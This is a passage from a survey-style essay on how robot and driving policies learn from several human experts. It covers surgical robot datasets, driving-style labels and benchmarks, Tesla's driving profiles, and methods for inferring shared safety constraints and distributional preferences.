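Funke and colleagues gave their videos random names and will not publish who made which recording. This protects the participants but prevents other researchers from conditioning on the person or checking whether a model has learned to recognise people. For robots, a technique label such as "heated instrument, five millimetres" could be a reasonable compromise. It gives a policy the information it needs and may apply to dozens of surgeons, although a label for a technique that only one surgeon uses would still identify that surgeon.

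### Whose technique surgical robots learn

Robot developers now have far more data than JIGSAWS offers, but not necessarily more information about the people operating the robots. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen et al., 2026) assembled 780 hours of video and matching robot movements from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. This includes 499 hours of operations on patients, 489 of which came from one manufacturer, CMR Surgical.

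Nelson and colleagues describe the collection by hours, recordings, robots and institutions, but do not say how many surgeons it includes. Each of the 119 datasets has a structured description. The fields they list include the type of robot, the collection method and the operator's skill level, for example "expert surgeon" or "machine-learning researcher", but not the surgeon's identity or technique.

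Some information about technique could be recovered from the recordings. The researchers labelled part of the CMR data by hand and trained a model to label the rest. In gallbladder operations, the model correctly identified the stage about 65% of the time and the gesture 56% of the time. These labels might show that a surgeon works in an unusual order, but they are too rough to show reliably which surgeons bring heat close to the bile duct.

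Nelson and colleagues write that the next action in a real operation depends partly on "surgeon preference". But GR00T-H, the robot policy they trained on 601 hours of the data, has no input for that preference. It has a separate output layer for each robot set-up, because cables stretch and wear differently on each machine and a shared layer would blur those differences. The same reasoning applies to surgeons, but the policy pools their data.

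The training mixture also affects whose technique counts. Nelson and colleagues limited CMR's operations to 20% of the training steps, although they make up about 81% of the hours, so that no one source would dominate. An hour from the other sources, many of which are laboratory benches, counts about 17 times as much as an hour of CMR's surgery on patients. This is reasonable for a policy that has to control many robots, but it lets laboratory operators, some of whom may not be surgeons, strongly influence how the robot moves.

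GR00T-H completed a full suturing exercise in 5 of 20 attempts, and the three other policies tested never did. These results measure whether the robot finished and don't show whose suturing technique it used.

A much smaller project has gone further with live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that learned to remove a rabbit's appendix. Sensors clipped to ordinary hand-held instruments recorded the surgeon's movements, so the demonstrations didn't require a robot. The researchers trained a diffusion policy on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, then tested it on four others. It completed three of the four operations, including the cut with a heated instrument, while a surgeon supervised and told it when to move to the next stage. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped the robot before the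 policy could act, and a surgeon finished by hand.

The 849 demonstrations are much less varied than one might expect from so many. They come from a single session and last 135 minutes in total. On each rabbit, the surgeon rehearsed the operation many times without current and cut the appendix with heat only once. Yee and colleagues don't state how many surgeons took part in that session. Two surgeons had recorded an earlier set on dead rabbits. The researchers used that set to choose the policy's design, but retrained the final policy from scratch on the recordings from live rabbits. The policy's inputs don't include the surgeon's identity or a label for the technique.

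If one surgeon made all the live recordings, the policy doesn't blend techniques, and a hospital buying it could at least find out whose technique it uses. If two surgeons made them, the policy could have dropped one surgeon's technique, as diffusion policies often do.

Yee and colleagues also found that copying a surgeon's movements more accurately can make a robot less safe. In simulation, they let training adjust more and more of the network that processes the images. The error in predicting the surgeon's actions fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each figure comes from only 16 runs, but the increase is too large to be chance. So a small gain in predicting gestures, like the one Zhan and Moore obtained with richer codes, is not evidence that a robot would operate better.

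Even a policy trained on one surgeon can end up using a technique the surgeon never used. In the live demonstrations, the instruments moved at up to about 110 millimetres per second, but the robot's controller allowed only 50. The slower speed may not matter for moving tissue aside, but with a heated instrument it gives the heat more time to spread, so a distance that was safe at the surgeon's speed may be too short at the robot's.

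## Driving data and cars on the road: styles, passengers and settings

A car's sensors can measure the distance to the vehicle ahead many times a second, so researchers have better records of how people drive than of how surgeons operate. Since 2025, Tesla owners have been able to choose among five driving styles, from Sloth to Mad Max.

### From movements to labels

Researchers usually describe driving style by the gap to the vehicle ahead, speed, acceleration and the frequency of lane changes. Which of these best separates drivers depends on the road. In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 50 people in a driving simulator. The drivers differed more in acceleration in towns, and more in lane changes and time to collision on motorways. Time to collision is the number of seconds before two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and direction.

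*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) turns such measurements into labels, marking each of nearly 30,000 short recordings of real driving in the United States and Singapore as aggressive, normal or conservative. It first uses a map to sort the recordings into situations such as lane following, merging and roundabouts. Hand-written rules then compare the car's movements with thresholds set mainly from all the recordings of that situation, so "aggressive" means roughly "unusually fast or abrupt for this kind of road". The table gives the rules for merging, and a recording that fits neither column is labelled normal.

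| Situation | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a main road with other vehicles present | High average speed, high peak acceleration, or speeding up | Low average speed |
| Joining an empty main road | High average speed or high peak acceleration | Low average speed |
| Already on the main road, where others may join | High average speed and high peak acceleration | Low average speed and steady acceleration |

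(The headings in the paper's supplement contradict its descriptions of who is merging. The table follows the descriptions.)

None of these rules measures the gap that the driver merged into, even though Hao and colleagues name gap choice as a main influence on merging style. Suppose two competent drivers join a busy road. One speeds up to match the traffic and merges well ahead of a lorry, and the other eases off and merges behind it. The first driver is labelled "aggressive" for speeding up near other vehicles, however wide the gap was. A third driver who creeps out at a steady 15 km/h and forces the lorry to brake is labelled "conservative". The merging labels therefore measure pace, which reveals little about technique and is only a rough guide to risk. The lane-following rules come closer to measuring risk, because they count how often the car was too close to the one ahead.

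Hao and colleagues also used a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about video, as a second labeller to classify each driver as seemingly assertive or cautious. A recording counts as aggressive if either labeller marks it that way, but as conservative only if both do, so the model can add aggressive labels but can't remove one that is wrong. If each labeller independently marked 10% of recordings as aggressive and 10% as conservative, the final labels would be 19% aggressive and 1% conservative. The real labellers presumably agree more often than that, but the published labels are also skewed towards aggressive, with 32% of lane changes labelled aggressive and 13% conservative.

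The recordings come from more than 16 drivers, but the dataset doesn't identify them, so nobody can check whether the same person keeps getting the same label, as we would expect if the labels described habits. Several "aggressive" recordings may come from one driver who was late one morning.

### A separate safety test for each style

Hao and colleagues also built a benchmark in which the standard for good driving changes with the style label. An aggressive car can accelerate 20% harder than a normal one before it loses points for comfort, while a conservative car loses them at 20% lower acceleration than a normal one. That seems reasonable, since people differ in how much jolting they mind. The benchmark also varies the limit on time to collision. A planned path fails if it would lead to a collision within 1.2 seconds for a conservative car, 1.0 for a normal one and 0.8 for an aggressive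 one. For a car closing on another at 50 km/h, those times equal gaps of about 17, 14 and 11 metres.

This is harder to defend. An aggressive driver might have a good reason for a short margin, as Surgeon B does, but the label records only how the person drove.

Three of the four driving networks scored higher when they received the style label as an input. The best rose from 79.3 to 84.1. However, when Hao and colleagues set that network's label to "conservative" for every recording, it still scored 83.9. Using the right label for each recording added only 0.2 points, so most of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps the changes to the network or the extra information in training. The labelled networks also came closer to the human driver's path, but the labels describe how the human drove in that same recording, so they may have given the networks information about that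 path.

### Fifty drivers, one at a time

Dong and colleagues adapt a car to each driver instead of using the three categories. For their benchmark, Person2Drive, 50 people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive four simulated routes of about a kilometre. Each person drove two routes eight times and the other two twice, which gave 55 hours of driving in all. The repetitions show how much one person's driving varies.

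Their method describes style with the ten measurements on which the drivers differed most. A network f, which they call a reward model, estimates these ten numbers from a path and a map of the scene. Training then adjusts the last part of a driving network until its planned paths give nearly the same numbers as the driver's own. In effect, driver i's reward for a path τ is

r_i(τ) = −‖f(τ) − s_i‖²

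where s_i is the driver's own style in that situation. This reward is highest when the car looks like its driver. It doesn't represent what the driver was trying to achieve, so if someone follows too closely out of inattention, the car earns points for doing the same.

Dong and colleagues measure success by comparing two sets of style numbers on a scale where 1 means identical. Two sets of drives by one person scored 0.941, and drives by two different people scored 0.681. The network averaged 0.665 before adaptation and 0.680 afterwards. The improvement was statistically significant and occurred for most drivers, but the adapted car still resembled its own driver only about as much as a stranger would. Adapting the network to a group of aggressive, normal or conservative drivers scored 0.61 to 0.62, lower than no adaptation. In a separate comparison of learning methods, inverse reinforcement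 learning scored lowest, at 0.659 against 0.706 for the style-matching method.

Adaptation didn't make the car noticeably worse at driving. On the Person2Drive routes, its success rate fell from 98.9% to 98.4%, while its driving score rose from 58 to 70.

### Three styles with almost the same score

*PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) asked fifteen participants to act out driving styles. They drove each simulated route three times, in random order. Under the conservative instruction they kept their speed low and yielded whenever possible, and under the neutral one they drove legally at a reasonable speed. The aggressive instruction was to go as fast as possible without crashing, to tailgate and to cut off merging vehicles.

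The recordings go into three databases, one per style. Several times a second, the car searches the chosen database for the two moments most like its present situation and uses them as examples to plan its path. To change style, it searches a different database, with no retraining. Choosing a database by style is a simple form of conditioning, but each database still pools recordings from 15 people, so the two examples may come from drivers with different techniques.

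The researchers tested the system on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes with hazards such as cyclists and sudden merges. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for every collision or traffic violation. The participants' speeds in the table come from different routes, so the comparison with the car is approximate.

| Style | Participants' speed (mph) | Car's speed (mph) | Driving score | Routes without a violation |
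|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 9.8 | 11.3 | 89.6 | 73.6% |
| Neutral | 13.2 | 12.3 | 87.6 | 69.5% |
| Aggressive | 17.5 | 13.5 | 88.7 | 72.6% |

The three driving scores are within 2.4% of one another, while speed rises by 19.8% from conservative to aggressive. Srewa and colleagues conclude that controlling the style doesn't harm the driving. The scores may instead be close because the styles are fairly mild. The participants drove 79% faster when told to drive aggressively than when told to drive conservatively, so the car reproduced only about a quarter of the difference. Drive My Way, an earlier method in the same test, increased its speed by 25% between the two styles, and its driving score fell by about 4%.

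The driving score also has no direct penalty for tailgating. A car can follow half a second behind another for a whole route and lose no points unless it hits something.

An average score can hide differences in safety between driving styles. *Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy with many reward weights for collisions, lane departures and progress, and gave it the weights as an input. Its conservative and aggressive settings got nearly the same average on Bench2Drive's five abilities, but for different reasons.

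| Ability | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 38 | 51 |
| Overtaking | 45 | 75 |
| Emergency braking | 80 | 70 |
| Giving way | 65 | 45 |
| Traffic signs | 72 | 65 |
| Average | 60 | 61 |

In the average, 30 points for overtaking make up for 20 lost on giving way. Han and colleagues then ran the policy on a small, slow automated vehicle, with 60 trials for each style. The vehicle collided five times on the aggressive setting and once each on the conservative and moderate settings. That difference could still be chance, but the vehicle also passed closer to obstacles and people on the aggressive setting, with an average minimum distance of 0.94 metres, compared with 1.41 metres on the conservative one.

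### A collision penalty of nearly zero

A study of a racing game shows most clearly what an "aggressive" reward contains. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) learned rewards for Gran Turismo 7 from 118 comparisons between recorded races. They learned only two of the reward's weights and kept the rest fixed.

| Weight | Default reward | Learned from aggressive preferences | Learned from timid preferences |
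|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Penalty for collisions | 0.5 | about 0 | 2.4 |

Cars trained on the aggressive reward hit other cars and left the track more often than cars trained on the default reward, but they did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish in better positions. Cars trained on the timid reward had fewer collisions and finished further back. Averaging the two learned rewards would give weights of 1.35 and 1.2, about the same balance between overtaking and collisions as in the default.

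However, these preferences came from the researchers rather than from racing drivers. They judged which race was more aggressive by counting collisions, overtaking attempts and trips off the track. Because they counted collisions as aggression, the missing penalty follows partly from their definition. A real driver may love overtaking and hate contact, and would need a high weight on both overtaking and avoiding contact. As with the merging labels, a single scale from timid to aggressive cannot represent that driver.

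The learning method, Soft-TAC, also matters for experts who disagree. It scores a reward by how well it agrees with the comparisons, but limits how much any one comparison can count. If 60% of experts prefer the first of two techniques and 40% the second, and d is the difference in reward between them, the average agreement is

0.6 tanh(αd) − 0.4 tanh(αd) = 0.2 tanh(αd)

where α sets how quickly the function levels off. This keeps rising as d grows, so the fit pushes the two techniques as far apart as training allows. The Bradley-Terry rule stops at 0.41 for the same answers. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, wrong labels don't change the best reward as long as each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong. That is useful when the 40% are slips. When they are experts who think the favoured technique dangerous, the method discards their view as noise. The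 paper leaves reconciling several experts to future work.

### Crashes too rare for a benchmark

On most trips, a short following gap causes no trouble and looks as safe as a long one. The difference matters when the car ahead brakes hard and the one behind reacts late. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed and the second starts braking 1.2 seconds after the first, a gap of 1.0 second ends in a collision and a gap of 2.5 seconds does not.

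Benchmarks contain far too few trips to reveal a difference in crash rates between driving styles. If a car completed all 220 Bench2Drive routes without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 1.4% per route. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 trips a year would crash 14 times a year. The designers fill the routes with hazards, so the results don't convert directly into crash rates on real roads. Crashes are rarer on ordinary roads, which makes differences even harder to detect. If one style crashed once in 100,000 trips and another crashed twice, a trial would need about 2.4 million trips with each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

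Current systems also make many mistakes. PersonaDrive committed a violation or failed to finish on more than a quarter of the routes in every style, and errors that common can easily hide the effect of a slightly shorter gap.

Another limitation of StyleDrive's benchmark is that its other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. They don't brake or swerve if the car under test cuts in ahead of them. The test can register a predicted collision, but it can't measure how often other drivers would have had to prevent one.

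### Whose style passengers want

All these systems are designed to reproduce a style that someone demonstrated or requested, but the person in the car may want a different one. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Basu and colleagues, participants tended to prefer an automated car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. The study was testing the common assumption that people want an automated car to drive as they do. Participants favoured the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively than that. Their preferences also varied with the driving situation.

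This is a problem for any method that learns a passenger's reward from the passenger's own driving, because even a perfect copy of that driving would be too aggressive for many passengers. This may be partly because people misjudge how they drive. They may also reasonably want more room as passengers, because a driver knows when they are about to brake, while a passenger has to trust the car. Having passengers compare rides would avoid the problem by measuring what they like instead of how they drive.

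In a newer study, Dong and colleagues asked 50 people to choose between a car adapted to their driving style and the original network, and 76% preferred the adapted car on one route and 72% on the other. This doesn't necessarily contradict Basu's result, because participants weren't offered a car that drove like them but kept a somewhat longer gap, which Basu's participants would probably have picked. Dong and colleagues also present their result as evidence that people can perceive a match in style, which is different from wanting to ride in a car that matches. Adding the more cautious car as a third option would be a fairly easy way to settle which one people prefer.

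### Driving profiles in Teslas

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. An early version offered Chill, Average and Assertive profiles. According to InsideEVs, the last two let the car roll through stop signs, so the system offered owners a bad and illegal habit as a choice of driving style.

The owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, now lists five speed profiles:

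| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lane as little as possible |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, also with frequent lane changes |

Tesla's default profile is Sloth, the most cautious of the five, so a driver who never opens the settings gets that style rather than an average of them all. Once a driver picks another profile, the car keeps it for later trips. The car sets its speed using the profile, the speed limit, the surrounding traffic and past data from other Teslas, so even with a personal setting, its speed partly reflects how other people's cars have driven.

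The Sloth and Mad Max profiles arrived in 2025 with a change that annoyed many owners: drivers could no longer set the system's maximum speed themselves. According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile instead, and a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed. In August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called the old control an "anti pattern" and indicated that it would not return, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026).

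Tesla's choice has some merit. Combining the Mad Max profile's lane changes with the Sloth profile's speed would make a car a nuisance and perhaps a danger, and a profile that sets both together can prevent such mixtures. But the maximum speed could instead be a separate limit that applies to every style, and a driver who wants to stay within the law has a good reason to ask for one.

The case for profiles also depends on each one staying the same. IT之家 reports that they can change considerably from one software update to the next. Some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the speed limit. Unsuitable speed is a common reason for drivers to take over. After an update, an owner who chose a profile based on months of experience may therefore be supervising a different driving style under the same name.

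Mad Max, the most assertive profile, soon drew questions from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Drivers had reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reports that the agency contacted Tesla for more information in October 2025 and said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the driver assistance system. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) puts the reports under review at 58, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those figures cover the whole system, so they can't show whether Mad Max is more dangerous than Chill. To compare the two, investigators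 would need to know which profile was active in each crash and how far people drive with each.

European regulators have concentrated on what drivers might believe about Tesla's system. In *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, Lambert (2026) reported in October that Tesla had renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading. It is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States. In an unconfirmed social media post, *特斯拉完全自动驾驶名称被收回*, 枫叶群舞Puzza (2026) writes that a November update lowered the maximum amount by which the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, in connection with European Union approval. If that is right, regulators have narrowed the range of available driving styles without having to decide which one is best.

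Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has faced the opposite complaint. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had made its cars more assertive because very passive driving was disrupting traffic. Waymo's taxis have no supervising driver to choose the driving style or take responsibility for it.

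## Constraint experiments: what merging does to safety margins

A driver can follow the next car more closely at low speed than at high speed, because a larger margin on one measure can make up for a smaller margin on another. Surgeons make similar trade-offs. In an invented example, Surgeon C pulls on the gallbladder with at most 2 newtons but works as close as 3 millimetres to the bile duct. Surgeon D stays at least 8 millimetres away but pulls with up to 4 newtons. Both get good results. An engineer wants to give a robot one limit on force and one on distance.

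Whether a merged pair of limits is safe depends on how injuries happen. The table shows the results for two hypothetical cases. In the first, pulling stretches the tissue, and each newton draws the duct one millimetre closer to the instrument. In the second, tissue can tear at forces above 2.5 newtons, and if it does, the instrument jerks forward by up to 7 millimetres.

| Limits | Force (N) | Distance (mm) | Clearance after stretching (mm) | If the danger is tearing |
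|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon C | 2 | 3 | 1 | No tear |
| Surgeon D | 4 | 8 | 4 | Instrument stops 1 mm short of the duct |
| Average of both | 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | Instrument can hit the duct |
| Strictest of both | 2 | 8 | 6 | No tear |
| Loosest of both | 4 | 3 | None | Instrument can hit the duct |

Averaging the two surgeons' techniques is safe if the danger is stretching, because the resulting clearance falls midway between theirs. If the danger is tearing, the average is unsafe because it lacks both surgeons' protections. C relies on never tearing the tissue, and D relies on having enough room if it tears.

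The strictest limits avoid both dangers but may make the operation impossible. From 8 millimetres away, D may need 4 newtons to expose the tissue, while C manages with 2 only by working closer. Neither surgeon would accept the loosest limits, but an engineer could easily set them by treating the greatest force and the shortest distance in the pooled recordings as each safe.

### Choosing one whole procedure at random

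The robot could instead pick one surgeon at random before each operation and follow that surgeon's technique throughout. Let J be a technique's expected harm, such as injuries per thousand operations. If the robot picks C with probability w, its expected harm is

J(mixture) = w J(C) + (1 − w) J(D)

If C's technique causes two injuries per thousand and D's causes four, choosing between them by coin toss causes three on average. A mixture's expected harm is the weighted average of the expected harms of its techniques, so if every technique stays within a limit on expected harm, every mixture does too. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) points out that the same is true of expected costs of any kind.

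A mixture of techniques can also meet a safety limit that one of the techniques breaks. If the limit is five injuries per thousand, a coin toss between techniques that cause two and eight just meets it on average, but half of the patients get the technique that causes eight. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, raise this problem with training methods whose guarantees cover only a mixture of policies, since any single policy in the mixture may violate the limit badly. A hospital should therefore require each technique to meet the limit by itself.

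The figures for each technique also have to come from similar patients. If D operates only on easy cases, D's injury rate doesn't show what would happen when a random draw assigns D's technique to a patient with scar tissue.

*Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) applies this kind of mixing to deciding when a diagnostic AI has ordered enough tests. The system draws one stopping rule at random for each patient and uses that rule until it diagnoses the patient or passes the case on. Among 367 emergency patients with abdominal pain, it diagnosed 78.8% itself and was wrong about 16.9% of those. With its own stopping rule, the AI diagnosed everyone and was wrong 30.8% of the time.

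Part of that improvement comes from skipping difficult cases. The figures are probably optimistic too, because the researchers had already looked at these patients' diagnoses while developing the method. When they split their development data in 20 ways, the mixture met its error and coverage targets in only six. They also warn that an acceptable overall error rate doesn't ensure safety for every group of patients.

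### Averaging actions or switching midway

The formula for mixtures doesn't apply if the robot averages the surgeons' movements or changes surgeon during an operation. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) has a small example from control theory. Two rules each steer a system back to its target, and three numbers describe how far off target it is. Starting from an error of (1, 0, 0), the next two steps are:

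| Rule | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Second rule | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average of both | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (5, 0, 0) |
| First rule, then second | (0, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 0) |

Either rule alone removes the error. Their average multiplies it by five every two steps, and alternating between them multiplies it by ten. Each rule moves the error to a place where its own next step removes it but the other rule's next step makes it ten times larger. Surgical techniques can work like this, since a surgeon may leave tissue in a position that is safe only if the surgeon's planned movement comes next.

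The general reason is that a policy's total return is neither convex nor concave in the policy, as *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) states. The returns of two policies therefore don't reliably bound the return of a policy halfway between them.

Some switching is harmless. *A Simple Loop Dwell Time Approach for Stability of Switched Systems* (2017) calculates how long a system has to stay with each rule to remain stable. In the example, either rule removes any error within three steps, so it is enough to stay with one rule for three steps before each switch. A surgical robot might similarly change techniques only between stages of an operation, after it has let go of the tissue. A diffusion policy that draws new noise every few movements has no such limit on when it can switch.

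### Why a shared limit is not a shared penalty

An engineer can try to learn only what the experts' techniques have in common, instead of merging them. A *constraint* is a limit that no amount of reward justifies breaking. Surgeons who disagree about speed or bleeding may still all observe the same constraints, and an engineer can use constraint inference to try to recover these from recordings.

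Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that learning a shared reward with a large penalty for dangerous actions can fail, because a suitable penalty may not exist. Suppose that drivers may take a risky shortcut on at most 30% of trips. One driver gains 1 unit of reward from it and another gains 5, and both take it on exactly 30% of trips. The 30% limit explains this behavior, but no single penalty does. A penalty of 1 would leave the first driver indifferent, but the second would still gain 4 and take the shortcut every time. A penalty of 5 would stop the first driver from ever taking it.

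### Forbidding what no expert did

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* introduced a method called MOCI in May 2026. MOCI uses expectation-maximisation to sort recordings into groups and learn a reward for each, while searching for constraints that all the groups share. Within group k, the usual exponential rule applies only to paths ξ that avoid every forbidden state:

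P(ξ) = exp(R_k(ξ)) / Z_k(C)

where R_k is the group's reward, C is the set of forbidden states, and Z_k adds up exp(R_k) over all paths that avoid C. Forbidding a state that no expert visited removes competing paths from Z_k, so the recorded paths become more likely. MOCI keeps forbidding whichever unvisited state raises the likelihood most, until the gain falls below a threshold.

Suppose three routes are equally good and the experts use only two. Forbidding the third raises the probability of each recording from a third to a half, which increases its log-likelihood by ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41. This exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so MOCI would forbid the route. The gain is 0.41 whether there are two recordings or 20, because MOCI averages over recordings. But if the third route were permitted, two recordings would both miss it by chance 44% of the time, while 20 would all miss it only 0.03% of the time.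 With few recordings, MOCI therefore needs a stricter threshold than its formula implies.

The test used a five-by-five grid with water that nobody could cross. Ten recordings came from a simulated traveller who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. MOCI's mean squared error in recovering the forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume one kind of expert. If every cell is either forbidden or not, MOCI got less than one cell out of 25 wrong, while the earlier methods got about six and nine wrong.

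Surprisingly little of this improvement came from separating the experts. Over 50 sets of recordings, the average error was 0.0233 with two groups and 0.0267 with one, a small difference given how much the results varied between sets. MOCI also marked some dry cells as forbidden just because neither traveller had gone there.

For Surgeons C and D, that tendency could help or hurt. If each state records force and distance together, neither surgeon uses the average of 3 newtons at 5.5 millimetres, so MOCI may forbid it. It may also forbid 2 newtons at 8 millimetres, which is at least as safe as what either surgeon does. If each state records only distance, MOCI can't limit force according to distance, and a robot could pull with 4 newtons at 3 millimetres.

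### Staying between the experts

Lindner and colleagues' method describes each expert by average features, such as speed or distance from other cars, and doesn't need to learn the experts' rewards. It permits any policy whose average features are a weighted average of the experts'. An ordinary learning algorithm then searches this set for the best policy for whatever new goal the engineer chooses.

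If all the experts are safe and every kind of harm is a weighted sum of the features, every permitted policy is safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

With force and distance as the only features, the permitted set for C and D is a straight line from 2 newtons at 3 millimetres to 4 newtons at 8. It excludes the loosest limits, but also the strictest ones, because the method has no information that more distance is safer. The average lies on the line. It is safe if the danger is stretching, but the guarantee doesn't cover tearing, which is not a weighted sum of force and distance. As with heat at two millimetres, adding a feature for the dangerous combination would fix this. The feature here would be a pull above 2.5 newtons within 7 millimetres of the duct, but the engineer could only add it if they already knew about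 tearing.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on grids and on a simulated road junction, where the demonstrators had different goals but shared limits on speed, distance and other risks. Its policies stayed within the limits, even when the method was trained on left and right turns and tested on driving straight ahead. At the junction, policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke limits that conflicted with their goals, such as those on speed and distance. On the grids, averaging the rewards learned from the experts also led to violations.

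The method needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well at the junction. Sometimes the learning algorithm couldn't find a policy in the permitted set, and the car stood still before the junction instead. That counts as safe in the simulator, but a surgical robot can't always stop safely halfway through an operation.

### One careless expert, or all too careful

Both methods assume that every demonstrator respects the true limits. MOCI can forbid only states that no expert visited, so a single visit to a state that should be forbidden removes that limit for everyone. If each recording has a 0.5% chance of containing such a visit, the chance of at least one is 63% in 200 recordings and 99% in 1,000. Collecting more data therefore makes MOCI more likely to miss the limit.

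Lindner and colleagues' method handles rare slips better, because one slip barely changes an expert's average, but it works badly when an expert routinely breaks the limit. If the true limit is five injuries per thousand operations and one surgeon causes ten, the permitted set still includes that surgeon's technique. A robot trained to work fast might well choose it if ignoring the limit is what makes the surgeon fast.

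Needless caution causes the opposite problem. If every surgeon stays 8 millimetres from the duct although 3 would be safe, Lindner and colleagues' method never allows a closer approach. MOCI may treat the habit as a limit or as a shared preference, depending on the threshold and the features. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) notes that many sets of limits fit the same demonstrations, so many methods look for the smallest set that explains them. This reduces excess caution, but the smallest set isn't necessarily the true one. The paper's own method expresses its limits as a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests, so a surgeon could read the limits and object to them.

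Newer work needs less data but makes similar assumptions. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), published in October, presents a method that learns from safe demonstrations alone. It models how the robot moves, generates nearby movements that would have earned more reward, and treats them as evidence of what is forbidden, since the expert didn't make them. In simulation, this gave safer results than an earlier method that also needs recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. But it assumes that the experts obey the limits and otherwise do nearly as well as they can, and its main version also assumes that the engineer knows their reward. A surgeon who keeps a needlessly long distance passes up safe improvements, which the method would learn to forbid.

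### Predicting a spread of scores

Comparisons let experts object to a technique directly, but a single reward hides their objections in a Borda count. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts a range of scores for each option. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

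where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

Suppose a careful technique has a score of 0 with almost no spread, and a brisk one has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula predicts that 60% of answers will favour the brisk technique. But the lowest 1% of the brisk technique's scores fall below about −2.1, so a system that optimises the low end chooses the careful technique.

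This comparison alone could not have shown which technique the experts disagree about. If the careful technique had the wide spread and the brisk one had none, 60% would still favour the brisk one. The model has to learn that from comparisons with other options, where, for instance, a technique that divides experts will sometimes lose even to a clearly inferior one.

The original test used chatbot answers. In half of the data, raters had picked the more helpful of two answers, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the model had no information about which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues then gave it pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick chatbots. The low end of the model's predicted scores is the value that only 1% of them fall below.

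| Model and training labels | Score used | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | Single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | Single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | Single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, both | Low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate scores, both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
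| Separate scores, both | Low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread did not help by itself, since both new models did worse than the standard one when judged by their means. The improvement from 25.1% to 13.4% came from using the low end of the spread, which reduced accuracy on helpfulness by two points. A model trained on harmlessness labels alone was far safer but judged helpfulness no better than chance. The test measured only which answers the reward models preferred, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

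### Adjustable caution

Later methods let the developer choose how much weight to give the lowest scores. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, leave the chatbot as it is and choose among several answers that it has generated. If n raters give an answer the scores R_1 to R_n, its value is

V = −(1/β) log[(1/n) Σ exp(−β R_i)]

When β is close to zero, V is close to the average score, and as β grows, V approaches the lowest one. Suppose nine out of ten experts give a technique a score of 3, the tenth gives it −10, and all ten give a familiar alternative 0. The average is 1.7. At β = 0.1, V is 0.6, so the technique still beats the alternative, but at β = 1, V is −7.7, and the tenth expert's score alone is enough to rank the technique below the alternative.

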